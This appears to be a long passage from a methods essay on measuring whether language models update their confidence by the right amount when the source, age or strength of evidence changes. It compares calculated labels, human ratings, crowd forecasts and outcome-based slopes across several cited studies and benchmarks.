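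Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to be influenced by repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The team trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities with a repeated table as the original model gave without it, so the training target was in effect a warranted shift of zero.

This, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.6 when a government source opposed an unattributed table. However, the model's preference for the government source without repetition also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. Against social media, that preference rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. The correction for repetition therefore also changed how much the model favoured each source, and we can't tell whether those changes were improvements without knowing how accurate the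 sources are.

In all of these cases, old models made forced choices without step-by-step reasoning. A current model that reasons before it answers might notice the duplicate.

### How age weakens a report

A page can be correct when its author writes it and wrong by the time someone reads it. To calculate how much confidence a page of a given age deserves, a researcher needs to know how long the kind of fact it states usually stays true.

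The simplest assumption is that a fact has the same chance of changing each day, however long it has already lasted. The chance that it still holds after a time t is then e^(−t/m), where m is the mean duration. Suppose the heads of one kind of agency stay for five years on average, and a page names Ada Voss as head of one. If the page is six months old, the chance that she is still in the post is e^(−0.1), or 0.90. If it is two years old, the chance is e^(−0.4), or 0.67. Changing the page's date from six months ago to two years ago therefore warrants a 6.7 deciban fall in log-odds.

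This edit preserves the conclusion only while the page is less than m × ln 2 old, which is about three and a half years here. After that, the chance that Voss is still in the post falls below one half, and a reader with nothing else to go on should answer no to "Is Ada Voss the head?" For a state that can change back, such as a bridge that opens and closes at equal rates, the chance settles at one half as the page ages, so an old page becomes uninformative.

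Estimating the mean duration takes dated records. If a researcher follows 200 such posts for ten years and counts 400 changes, the mean duration is 2,000 post-years divided by 400, or five years. She should count each kind of fact separately, because an average over mayors and mountain heights would be wrong for both. The label in decibans turns out to be surprisingly insensitive to this estimate if the page was certainly correct when it appeared, but much more sensitive if it was not:

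| Mean duration | Warranted fall, page certainly correct at its date | Warranted fall, page 90% likely to be correct at its date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.2 decibans | 5.7 decibans |
| 5 years | 6.7 decibans | 4.6 decibans |
| 8 years | 6.4 decibans | 3.7 decibans |
| 50 years | 6.1 decibans | 1.1 decibans |

In the middle column, the fall approaches 6.0 decibans as facts last longer, because the two-year-old page has had four times as long to go out of date. For a very durable fact, both risks of error are tiny. In the right-hand column, the ordinary chance that the page was wrong from the start is much larger than those risks, so the warranted fall shrinks towards zero. A label for a date therefore also needs a label for the source. The calculation ignores the small chance that a wrong page has since become right.

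For a fact that doesn't change, such as the boiling point of a compound, a source's age matters only if methods have improved. If older measurements were right 85% of the time and newer ones are right 90% of the time, the difference on a yes-or-no question is 2.0 decibans. The timeliness contrast in SciQ mostly involves such facts, so labeling it would require estimating how often texts from before the 18th century were right about chemistry or biology.

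A constant rate of change is a poor assumption for facts that change on a schedule. If a mayor serves a fixed four-year term, a two-year-old page from just after an election may still be reliable, while a six-month-old page from just before one may not be. The label should depend on whether an election has been held since the page appeared. A model that ignores the page's age and checks the electoral calendar would be reasoning well but would be scored as wrong under the exponential formula.

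### Models compared with an ideal observer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used calculated answers in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and read each model's confidence from its token probabilities. A second prompt told the model what another language model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the team could choose whether it agreed. They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer.

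The ideal observer in this experiment updates the model's first confidence by Bayes' rule, using the adviser's stated accuracy. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as it moved the ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far. The figures were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o.

These ratios compare changes in probability, which makes overreaction to supporting advice look smaller than it is, because confidence can't rise above 1. Suppose a model starts at 0.75 and gives 80% accurate advice twice its proper weight in decibans. Its confidence moves 1.8 times as far as it should after opposing advice but only 1.3 times as far after supporting advice. But the choice of scale probably doesn't explain the whole asymmetry. For a model that starts at 0.75 and receives 60% accurate advice,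 ratios of 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice correspond to shifts of 4.2 and 2.0 decibans, when both should be 1.8.

The clearest failure came from advice with a warranted shift of zero. An adviser that is right 50% of the time on a two-way question provides no information. Yet when Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice from such an adviser changed most answers that it had held with less than 0.77 confidence. An ideal observer changes its answer only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy, so the two sets of thresholds are easy to compare:

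| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Ideal threshold for changing the answer | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The observed thresholds imply that the model gave the advice weights of 5.2, 10.6 and 13.8 decibans, when it should have given 0, 1.8 and 3.7. The implied weights somewhat overstate the effect of the advice, because the model sometimes changed a hidden answer even without advice. People can make a similar mistake. In one experiment in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, participants learned from sources they knew to be fully unreliable.

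Supporting advice is the relevant case for conclusion-preserving edits. Its ratio of 1.095 is close to 1, but this is an average over all the accuracies, so a model could achieve it by moving too far on weak advice and not far enough on strong advice. Kumaran and colleagues found that the pattern of updates differed from the ideal observer's for both kinds of advice. Each model answered each question under all 36 combinations of conditions, so the data already include pairs such as supporting advice at 60% and at 90% accuracy. Comparing the shift within each of these pairs with the calculated 7.8 decibans would be a direct test.

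Gemma 3 12B's confidence rose by about 0.21 when it could see its own first answer, even though the answer contained no new information, so a researcher should not leave that answer visible when measuring the second half of a pair. The raw token probabilities were also too extreme, and the team had to correct them, dividing all log-odds by 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. Without this correction, every observed shift would have looked 3.3 times as large, and the model's overreaction would have seemed far worse.

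*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, by Ilanyan and Jain, reports a more basic problem in poker. They asked Llama-3.1-70B about its opponent's hand during two-player games and collected 1,084 sets of beliefs. They compared these with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards and the other also on the opponent's actions. The model's updates were 3 to 6 times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The model also put the probability that its opponent held a "trash" hand at 17%, when the calculated figure was 66%.

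The low correlation is a worse problem than the excessive size of the shifts. If a model always moved four times too far, a user could divide its shifts by four. But a correlation of 0.06 means the size of the correct update accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in the model's updates, so no such correction would help. Ilanyan and Jain describe updates of nearly fixed size, whatever the strength of the evidence. Their second calculated answer depends on how the opponent plays each kind of hand, so a model that expected a different style of play should update differently, but this alone seems unlikely to reduce the correlation to almost nothing.

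*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured the same model's beliefs in repeated games and found that its internal belief updates were about the right size in early rounds and too small later. In early rounds, beliefs read from the model's internals also followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs it stated in words. The "three to six times too large" result therefore applies to one task and one way of asking, and shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of Llama-3.1-70B.

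The rational final belief also depends on the starting probabilities, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives every model the same ones. Kumaran and colleagues instead used each model's own first confidence. A shared starting point makes final beliefs comparable across models, but a model that actually started from different probabilities may seem to update wrongly even if it updated correctly. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues extend the comparison with a rational reasoner to multi-turn conversations. In long conversations, errors about the starting point and errors in updating become harder to separate unless evaluators record the model's confidence at every turn.

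### Sources without a known error rate

The main objection to calculated labels is that the error rates of real sources are rarely known. Nobody can look up how often a particular journal or forum is right about blood pressure drugs, for example. A label calculated from a guessed error rate would look precise but be no more reliable than the guess.

One reply is to give the label as a range. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions about drugs like tarvex, a medical journal is right between 80% and 95% of the time and an anonymous forum post between 55% and 75%. The warranted fall in confidence when the source changes from the journal to the forum post is then between 1.2 decibans (80% for the journal, 75% for the post) and 11.9 decibans (95% and 55%).

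This range is wide but still useful. A model fails if its confidence stays the same or falls by 20 decibans. But if the true figure were 4 decibans, a model that moved 2.58 times as far, an overreaction as large as the one Kumaran and colleagues found for opposing advice, would fall by 10.3 and still pass. If the two accuracy ranges overlapped, the label would include zero, and even a model that ignored the source would pass.

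Some edits give much tighter ranges than others, because much of the uncertainty can cancel when the same unknown quantity affects both versions of a pair. For example, if the mean duration of a post is between three and eight years, and the page was certainly correct when it appeared, the label for the date edit is between 6.4 and 7.2 decibans. The uncertainty does not cancel this way in a comparison of two different sources, because each has its own unknown error rate.

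Checking a source's record gives only a rough estimate of how much weight its reports deserve. If a source was right in 90 of 100 checked reports, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%, so the weight of one report could be anywhere from about 7 to 12 decibans. Narrowing this to within a deciban or so would take many more checks, on questions similar to the one in the test.

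A reader who is unsure of a source's accuracy can still calculate a single warranted shift. If they think the source is equally likely to be right 60% or 90% of the time, they should treat one report from it as coming from a 75% source, which gives a shift of 4.8 decibans. The range is needed because reasonable readers would choose different averages, and a model shouldn't fail for choosing one of them.

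Invented sources with stated records avoid the problem but test a narrower skill. A model that responds perfectly to "right 90% of the time" has shown that it can use a percentage, but it might still give a forum post as much weight as a trial when neither comes with a number. Stated records work well for checking a measurement method because the correct shift is known exactly. The formulas still convert accuracies into labels for ordinary sources, but someone has to judge what accuracies are plausible for a journal or a forum.

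## Labels from human judgement

When nobody knows how often a journal or a forum is right, a researcher can ask people how much the choice of source should matter. What she learns depends on the question. For the two tarvex reports, one on 1,200 patients and one on 60, she can collect five kinds of label, listed here from least to most informative:

| Kind of label | What she asks each rater | What she can check about a model |
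|---|---|---|
| Direction | Does this report make it more or less likely that tarvex lowers blood pressure? | Whether confidence moves the right way after the report |
| Ranking | Which report supports the claim more? | Whether confidence is higher after the stronger version |
| Strength category | Is the support weak, moderate or strong? | Whether confidence rises more for higher categories |
| Two probabilities | How likely is the claim, given each report? | How far the observed shift is from the warranted shift |
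| Distribution | The same question, put to 25 or more people | Whether the shift lies within the range of human opinion |

### Direction and ranking

Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, collected direction labels for their δ-NLI dataset by asking crowd workers to write the evidence. In one item, two men and a dog are standing among green hills, and the hypothesis is that the men are farmers. Workers wrote that the dog is a sheepdog, which makes the hypothesis more likely, and that the men are studying a tour map, which makes it less likely. Other workers judged the sentences and confirmed the intended direction for 87% to 90% of the strengthening sentences, but for only 69% to 85% of the weakening ones.

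RoBERTa, a small language model that the team trained to predict the direction, came within two points of human accuracy on all three parts of the dataset. But it was also right 65% to 72% of the time when given only the new sentence, without the hypothesis, where guessing would give about 50%. The workers' wording evidently contained clues to the direction. Copying a sentence and changing one number, as in the tarvex pair, avoids such clues.

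Direction labels are of little use for conclusion-preserving edits, because both versions support the same claim and get the same label, so the researcher needs at least a ranking. In *BIRD*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected rankings for pairs of conditions that favour the same outcome. They first asked seven raters for probabilities, but the raters reached no consensus. They then asked five raters which condition gave more support, or whether the two were equal, and added two more raters when fewer than four agreed. They kept 350 of the 450 pairs, about 12% of which were ties.

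These labels revealed a failure that counting correct answers would have missed. When GPT-4 gave a probability for each condition separately, the order of its probabilities scored 0.29 for agreement with the human ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing would be expected to score 0.33. When GPT-4 saw both conditions together and picked one, it scored 0.54. GPT-4 is an old model, so the comparison is worth repeating on newer ones.

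Dropping the 100 disputed pairs probably made the test easier. Even a unanimous ranking doesn't mean the difference is large, since nearly everyone would rank a 90% bulletin above an 89% one.

### Strength in words

The workers who checked the δ-NLI sentences used a five-point scale, from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.62 and 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One reason may be that nobody had defined "a lot". A rater who thinks in percentage points will call any evidence weak if the claim was already nearly certain.

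Forensic scientists use likelihood ratios to define words for the strength of evidence. In an example scale in the 2015 guideline of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, "weak support" means a ratio of 2 to 10, "moderate support" 10 to 100, and "moderately strong support" 100 to 1,000. The scale ends with "extremely strong support", for ratios above a million. In decibans, the first three bands are 3 to 10, 10 to 20, and 20 to 30.

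Converting an expert's verbal grade back into numbers gives only a band of likelihood ratios. If an expert grades one report "moderate" and another "weak", the difference could be anything from 0 to 17 decibans. The bands are also too wide to distinguish between everyday sources. A bulletin that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time both give weak support, although changing the first to the second should lower confidence by 5.9 decibans. A researcher who has access to the expert should ask for the ratio itself.

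Many medical organisations use GRADE to rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. None of these ratings corresponds to a ratio. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise results or inconsistency between studies, and can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. Several of these criteria match the edits to the tarvex sentence, so GRADE is a good guide to which version is stronger.

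The rating is a poor guide to how much stronger one body of evidence is than another. It describes how close the true effect is likely to be to the estimate, so evidence that a drug does nothing can also be rated "high". None of the four levels corresponds to a fixed probability that tarvex works. The steps between levels aren't necessarily equal either, so coding them as 4, 3, 2 and 1 and averaging them assumes a spacing that the scale doesn't define.

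Assigning percentages to words can also go wrong on the log-odds scale. BIRD has a language model choose among seven phrases and converts each phrase to a fixed probability, with "likely" at 80% and "very likely" at 100%. Feng and colleagues report that slight changes to these values made no noticeable difference to their results. The values would fail as labels for shifts in confidence, because the step from 80% to 100% is infinite in decibans.

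### Probabilities from a few raters and from many

Asking people for numbers directly avoids the conversion, but their numbers vary a lot. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers use a slider to rate how likely a hypothesis was, given a short premise. Their dataset, UNLI, has 61,597 items, each labeled with the average of two or three ratings. For example, given that a man is singing into a microphone, "a man is performing on stage" is labeled 84% and "a man performing in a bar" is labeled 14%.

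To measure agreement, the team collected three new ratings per item for part of the data and compared their average with the original label. The correlation was 0.70 and the mean squared error 0.0759, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 28 percentage points. That is more than the 24 points separating the two bridge bulletins at a starting confidence of 0.60. Some of this error would cancel if the same people rated both versions of a pair, because a person who rates everything high would rate both versions high. UNLI asked for only one probability per item, so its data can't show how much.

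Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, point out that UNLI includes only average ratings. A label near 0.5 could mean that two raters chose the middle, or that they chose opposite ends. They also suspect that raters didn't know how to rate claims that the premise neither supports nor contradicts, because many of these have labels near 0. I find this less convincing, since such a claim can also be improbable. Most singers on a stage are not on *American Idol*, so a label of 0.01 for the claim that a singer is on the show seems reasonable. A rating taken before the evidence would show whether the premise had lowered the probability or the claim was already unlikely.

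The ends of the slider cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues stretched the scale near 0 and 1 so raters could express fine differences there. As a result, the label for "the car is going fast", given a race car sitting in the pits, is about 3 in 10 million. Written as a percentage, a label of 5 in 10,000 would look almost the same, but the two are about 32 decibans apart. I doubt any rater meant to express that difference. A shift calculated from such values would mostly reflect the slider's design.

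Using more raters makes the labels much more reliable. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbCOPA, a dataset with 25 to 30 ratings for each of 210 items, such as how likely it is that crops perished after a drought. When 30 new people rated 30 of the items, their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the originals. With another 30 people and slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97.

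Individuals still disagreed, most of all about claims of middling likelihood, and they did not closely agree on a medium rating for any item. This matters for graded labels because weakening a source often moves a reader from near certainty into that middle range. However, the ratings for each item were consistent with a single peak, so an average is less likely to hide two opposing groups than it is in UNLI.

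A researcher who has the whole distribution of human ratings can score a model by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's ratings would have to move to match the human ones. Kamath and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, sampling each 30 times per item. Every model was much further from the original raters than a new group of people was. The models rarely gave middling values, and their answers varied less than people's. Varying less is not an error in itself, since a model that answers 0.7 every time may be weighing the evidence perfectly well when 30 people range from 0.5 to 0.9. To label the warranted shift in confidence, the researcher needs the centre of the human distribution and an estimate of how precisely she knows it.

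### A crowd's forecasts before and after the news

Forecasting websites record probabilities before and after news appears, so researchers don't have to recruit raters. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts of public events into a running community probability. The paper's benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a yes-or-no question with a news item. To find the news, the researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one with the text most similar to the comment.

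A model first gives its confidence as of the question's opening date, without any news. It then gives its confidence again as of the article's date, with the news item in the prompt. The reference is the change in the community forecast between those two dates.

The six models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, matched the crowd's direction (up, down or unchanged) in 21% to 35% of cases. Random guessing would match a third. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that models often track the right direction. The best model reached 49% when the team asked it directly which way the news should move the forecast.

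The paper also concludes that the models shift too little. But as Jhang notes, it doesn't directly compare the size of the models' shifts with the crowd's. It reports the squared difference between them, which is the same whether a model's shift is 10 points too small or 10 points too large.

There is a further problem in how the paper converts the crowd's probabilities before comparing them. If P is the probability that the crowd gave to the outcome that eventually happened, the reference confidence is

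h = σ((ln P − ln 0.5) ÷ ln 2)

where σ(x) is 1/(1+e^(−x)). This leaves 0.5 unchanged but turns certainty into 0.73. It also treats rises and falls differently:

| Crowd's probability | Change in log-odds | Change after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.60 to 0.90 | +7.8 decibans | +13 points |
| From 0.40 to 0.10 | −7.8 decibans | −33 points |

The paper doesn't describe a matching conversion for the models' stated confidence, so a model that copied the crowd's probabilities exactly could still score poorly on the size of its shifts. Using the crowd's log-odds at both dates would be simpler and treat both directions alike.

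An even larger problem is that the crowd may have been responding to other news. The change in its forecast reflects everything that happened between the question's opening and the article, which could be months, while the model is given only one article. When Yuan and colleagues gave three of the models all the matched articles from that period, agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for one and from 34% to 30% for another, and barely changed for the smallest. Missing news is therefore probably not the only reason for the poor agreement, although forecasters surely read articles that the search didn't find. Forecasts also change without any news, because an event that must happen before December becomes less likely with each uneventful month. Comparing the crowd's forecasts from a day or two before and after the article would reduce both problems.

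Even a perfect version of this crowd reference would not provide a label for a conclusion-preserving edit, because the crowd saw only the published article. Nobody knows what it would have forecast if the same report had come from an anonymous post. To find out, a researcher would have to recruit forecasters and randomly assign half to each version.

### Whether people move far enough

So far I have treated human shifts as the standard, but people often change their confidence less than Bayes' rule requires. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards studied this with problems that have exact answers. A bag contains either 700 red chips and 300 blue ones or the reverse, with equal probability. Someone draws 12 chips, returning each to the bag before the next draw, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people put the probability that the bag is mostly red between 0.7 and 0.8, but the correct answer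 is 0.97.

By Bayes' rule, the draws should shift the log-odds by 14.7 decibans, but people shift theirs by only 3.7 to 6.0. Edwards called this under-adjustment conservatism. If people this conservative supplied the labels, a model that followed Bayes' rule exactly would appear to overreact by a factor of about 2.5 to 4.

It isn't clear that the same factor applies to sentences about trials and journals. People may fall short partly because they doubt that the draws are random. On other tasks, they adjust their confidence too much. Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin argued in 1992 that people attend mainly to how striking the evidence is and too little to its reliability or the sample size. If so, human labels may be particularly unreliable for conclusion-preserving edits, which often change reliability and sample size.

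People also disagree for good reasons. One rater may know that small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished, and so discount the 60-patient report more than a rater who doesn't. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreements about what a text implies often persist as researchers collect more ratings and vary the amount of context. Measuring shifts in log-odds removes differences in raters' starting confidence, but not in how much weight they give the evidence. If half the raters move by 2 decibans and half by 10, the average of 6 matches neither group, so the researcher should report both.

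Human judgements may still be the best labels available for sources without a known error rate. Learning whether a forum post's claim was true would not reveal how much confidence the post had deserved. ProbCOPA shows that averages over enough people are stable, and specialists may know things about a type of source that no formula includes. But averages would also be stable if all the raters shared a bias. To detect such a bias, the researcher can mix in items such as the bridge bulletins, for which she can calculate the warranted shift in confidence, and compare it with her raters' shifts.

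### From five raters to one label

Suppose five people rate the probability that tarvex lowers blood pressure. Each sees the 1,200-patient version and, some time later, the 60-patient version among other items.

| Rater | 1,200 patients | 60 patients | Fall in points | Fall in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 15 | 4.8 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 15 | 6.8 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 10 | 2.3 |
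| D | 0.85 | 0.60 | 25 | 5.8 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.0 |

The researcher converts each rater's values to log-odds, subtracts, and then averages the differences. The mean fall is 4.3 decibans, with a standard deviation of 2.1. With five raters, the standard error is 2.1/√5 = 0.94, and a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, from 1.7 to 6.9 decibans. The label is this mean fall with its interval. A model that gave 0.90 for the large trial should give about 0.77 for the small one, and anything between 0.65 and 0.86 would be consistent with the label.

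The interval shows how precisely five raters determine the average of all similar raters, not how much individual raters differ. With 28 raters and the same spread, it would shrink to between 3.5 and 5.1 decibans, but some raters would still move by 2 and others by 7.

A rating of 100% can't be used in the calculation, because its log-odds are infinite. If rater B had given 1.00 for the large trial, the mean fall would be 5.8 decibans if the researcher replaced that rating with 0.99, and 7.8 if she replaced it with 0.999. The median fall would be 4.8 in either case, the same as with B's real answer, so the median is a safer label when some raters use the ends of the scale.

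Finally, she looks at how the same five people did on the bridge bulletins. Suppose they moved by 5.2 decibans on average when the correct figure was 7.8, or two-thirds as far as they should have. If she believes they are equally conservative about drug trials, she can multiply the tarvex label by 1.5, which gives 6.5 decibans with an interval from 2.6 to 10.4. The true interval is wider, because five people's answers about a bridge give only a rough estimate of how conservative they are about medicine. She should publish the raw ratings with the corrected label, so that anyone who doubts the correction can undo it.

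## Labels from what turned out to be true

Many claims are eventually settled, for example when a later experiment shows whether a drug acts on a gene. Thousands of these outcomes can show whether a model's shifts in confidence are the right size on average, without anyone having to label the items. A single outcome can't show how much confidence a report deserved, because a weak report may happen to be right.

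### From outcomes to a slope

Suppose a model starts at 0.50 on 2,000 unrelated claims. For 1,000 of them, it reads a report that leaves its confidence unchanged, and 500 of those claims prove true. For the other 1,000, it reads a report that raises its confidence by 10 decibans, to 0.91. If that shift were the right size, about 909 of these claims would prove true, but suppose only 715 do. The odds of truth are then 715/285, which is 4.0 decibans higher than in the first group. The model moved by 10 decibans when the outcomes justified 4, so multiplying its shifts by 0.4 would correct them on average.

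The same comparison works for any starting point. Let ℓ be the model's log-odds before a report and w its shift. If the model is calibrated, claims to which it gives a probability p prove true a fraction p of the time. Provided this holds whatever the starting point, the log-odds of truth after the report are ℓ + w. Among claims with the same ℓ and no shift, they are ℓ. Subtracting gives

log-odds of truth after a shift of w − log-odds of truth after no shift = w

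The left-hand side, ψ, plotted against w, should form a straight line through zero with a slope, β, of 1. If β is below 1, the outcomes changed less than the model's confidence did, so its updates are too large. If β is above 1, they are too small. In studies that plot the model's shift against the correct one, the slope is read the other way, so a slope above 1 means the updates are too large. The starting level cancels in the subtraction, so a model whose log-odds are always 5 decibans too low can still have a β of 1.

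Noé, Nautsch and colleagues call the underlying property idempotence in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025). Idempotence means that the weight of evidence of a calibrated weight is the weight itself, so learning that a calibrated model moved by 10 decibans provides 10 decibans of evidence.

The property also restricts how widely the shifts can spread. If they follow a bell curve with an average of μ decibans on true claims, their variance must be 8.7μ. An average of 5 decibans therefore requires a standard deviation of 6.6, so about 22% of the shifts on true claims should point the wrong way. Doubling every shift would double the average but quadruple the variance. A model with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 13.2 is therefore shifting its confidence twice as far as it should.

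Economists use a measure closely related to β to study forecasts of quantities such as inflation. They regress the forecast error (the actual value minus the forecast) on the latest revision to the forecast. If a forecaster raises a forecast from 100 to 110 when the news justified only 104, the error averages −6 on a revision of 10, so the coefficient is −0.6. This corresponds to β − 1 when β is 0.4. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports this regression for a language model that predicted the next two values of a series from the previous 40. The coefficient was negative in all six conditions, which differed in how persistent the series was.

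### EDB-Bio

Igoe and colleagues used EDB-Bio, a benchmark they built from published biological data, to measure β for seven models. It has 96,000 training episodes and 6,000 test episodes. Each episode contains a claim and up to 16 experimental results. A further experiment, withheld from the model, settles whether the claim is true.

| Field | Example of a claim | What counts as support |
|---|---|---|
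| Drug effects on cancer cells | Encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in the cell line SNU-1 | A statistically significant change in that direction, above a minimum size |
| Genes that cancer cells need | The cell line MERO25 needs the gene DIS3L to grow | A clear loss of growth when researchers disable the gene |
| Genetic associations | One version of a DNA variant lowers a particular blood-lipid ratio | An association in that direction with p below 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

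In the encorafenib episode, the drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cell line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin cell line. A reader has to judge how much either result matters for SNU-1, a cell line from the digestive tract. The hidden experiment supported the claim.

Specialists ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. For drug claims, they ranked the same drug in another cell line highest, followed in order by drugs with the same mechanism, other drugs in the same cell line, a summary of the drug's effects across the genome, and unrelated experiments.

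To observe individual updates, the team took 256 test episodes per field and asked each model for a probability before any evidence and again after each of 16 results. This gave about 12,300 shifts per model. They set aside shifts of exactly zero and sorted the rest into five groups, from the largest falls to the largest rises. They then compared each group's outcomes with those of the group nearest zero, among shifts that began at similar confidence. If x is a group's average shift relative to that reference group, the slope of the best-fitting line through zero is

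β = Σxψ ÷ Σx²

Large shifts affect β the most. If the groups' shifts are −8, −3, 3 and 8 decibans and the outcomes justify shifts of −4, −2, 2 and 4, β is 76/146, or 0.52. This is much closer to the ratio for the large shifts (0.50) than to the ratio for the small ones (0.67).

### Training with a proper scoring rule

The team also trained three versions of an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and named them Ibis0. Two of them state a probability in words, one after writing out its reasoning and one without doing so. Their training reward was based on the Brier score, (p − θ)², where p is the stated probability and θ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

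The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability that the claim is true. If claims of some kind are true with frequency q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

which is smallest when p equals q. A penalty of |p − θ| looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. On claims that are true 70% of the time, it averages 0.42 for a model that states 0.7 and only 0.30 for one that states 1, so it would train a model to exaggerate.

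The third version is a classifier, which outputs a single number instead of text. The team trained it with another proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

| Model | β | Brier score | Chance of ranking a true claim above a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.334 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | between 0.13 and 0.89 | 0.288 | 0.74 |
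| Claude Opus 5 | between 0.13 and 0.89 | 0.277 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.41 | 0.177 | 0.82 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.89 | 0.193 | 0.77 |

Every model had a β below 1, and only the interval for Ibis0 without reasoning included 1. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked claims fairly well but scored worse than always answering 0.5 would have, mainly because their probabilities were too low. When the team fitted a two-number correction to GPT-5.6 Sol's log-odds using known outcomes, its Brier score improved from 0.288 to 0.206, while its ranking of claims barely changed.

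The classifier made the best forecasts, but the outcomes justified only 41% of its average movement. This may be partly because its forecasts didn't rest only on the evidence. On genetic associations, it gave the correct outcome an average probability of 0.729 before reading any results, and all 16 results added only 0.05. Errors in successive updates can also cancel out. A rise of 10 decibans followed by a fall of 6 ends in the same place as a single rise of 4, and the Brier score measures only the final probability.

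Some of the apparent overreaction in the other models is random noise, because they can give slightly different probabilities each time and the team drew only one answer at each step. If the real shifts have a standard deviation of 3 decibans and the noise does too, a model with perfectly sized updates would have a β of about 0.5. Averaging four answers at each step would raise this to about 0.8. The classifier's output has no such noise, so its β of 0.41 is more reliable than Qwen3's 0.13.

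### Order, contradiction and relevance

The order of the results in an episode is random, so it should not affect confidence. To test whether it does, the team placed one persuasive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among the same neutral results. Compared with the later positions, putting it first raised the classifier's confidence by 1.01 decibans and Qwen3's by 0.69 when it answered without reasoning. Claude Opus 5's confidence fell by 0.27, and GPT-5.6 Sol's showed no clear change. These effects are small next to the 7.8 decibans that the two bridge bulletins warrant, but a researcher testing subtler edits should still randomise the order.

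The models differed far more when the evidence conflicted. The team took a supporting result, made a copy with the effect reversed, and compared the weight of the pair with the sum of the two separate weights. The gap averaged 7.5 decibans for Qwen3 without reasoning, 4.2 for the classifier, 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sum is an imperfect standard here because two records that contradict each other so exactly are not independent, and a careful reader might suspect an error.

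The sizes of the models' updates also matched the specialists' relevance rankings poorly. The correlation was highest for Ibis0 without reasoning, at only 0.18 to 0.37 depending on the field. On genetic associations, every model gave more weight to evidence linking the same variant to another trait than to evidence linking a different variant in the same gene to the same trait, although the specialists had ranked the latter higher. On drug claims, the models gave too little weight, by the specialists' standard, to evidence about drugs with the same mechanism.

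Igoe and colleagues accept that the specialists' ranking may be partly at fault. One record labels artesunate, a malaria drug, as having the same mechanism as belumosudil, but the two drugs share only the broad category "inhibitor/antagonist". A model that gave that record little weight was probably right. Counting how often claims prove true after a supporting result from each tier could help settle such disputes.

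### What a slope of 1 can hide

Suppose a model reads many bulletins, each reporting a bridge as open or closed, with a note giving the source's accuracy. Half come from a source that is right 90% of the time and half from one that is right 60% of the time. Each bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. The model ignores the note and always moves 4.8 decibans toward what the bulletin reports. The bulletins are right 75% of the time overall, which justifies a move of 4.8 decibans, so β is 1. But when a researcher changes the note from 90% to 60%, the model's confidence stays the same, although it should fall by 7.8 decibans. A β of 1 therefore can't show that the model responded correctly to any particular pair.

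Calculating β separately for each source would reveal the problem. β would be 2.0 for the 90% bulletins, where the model moves half as far as it should, and 0.37 for the 60% bulletins, where it moves almost three times as far as it should.

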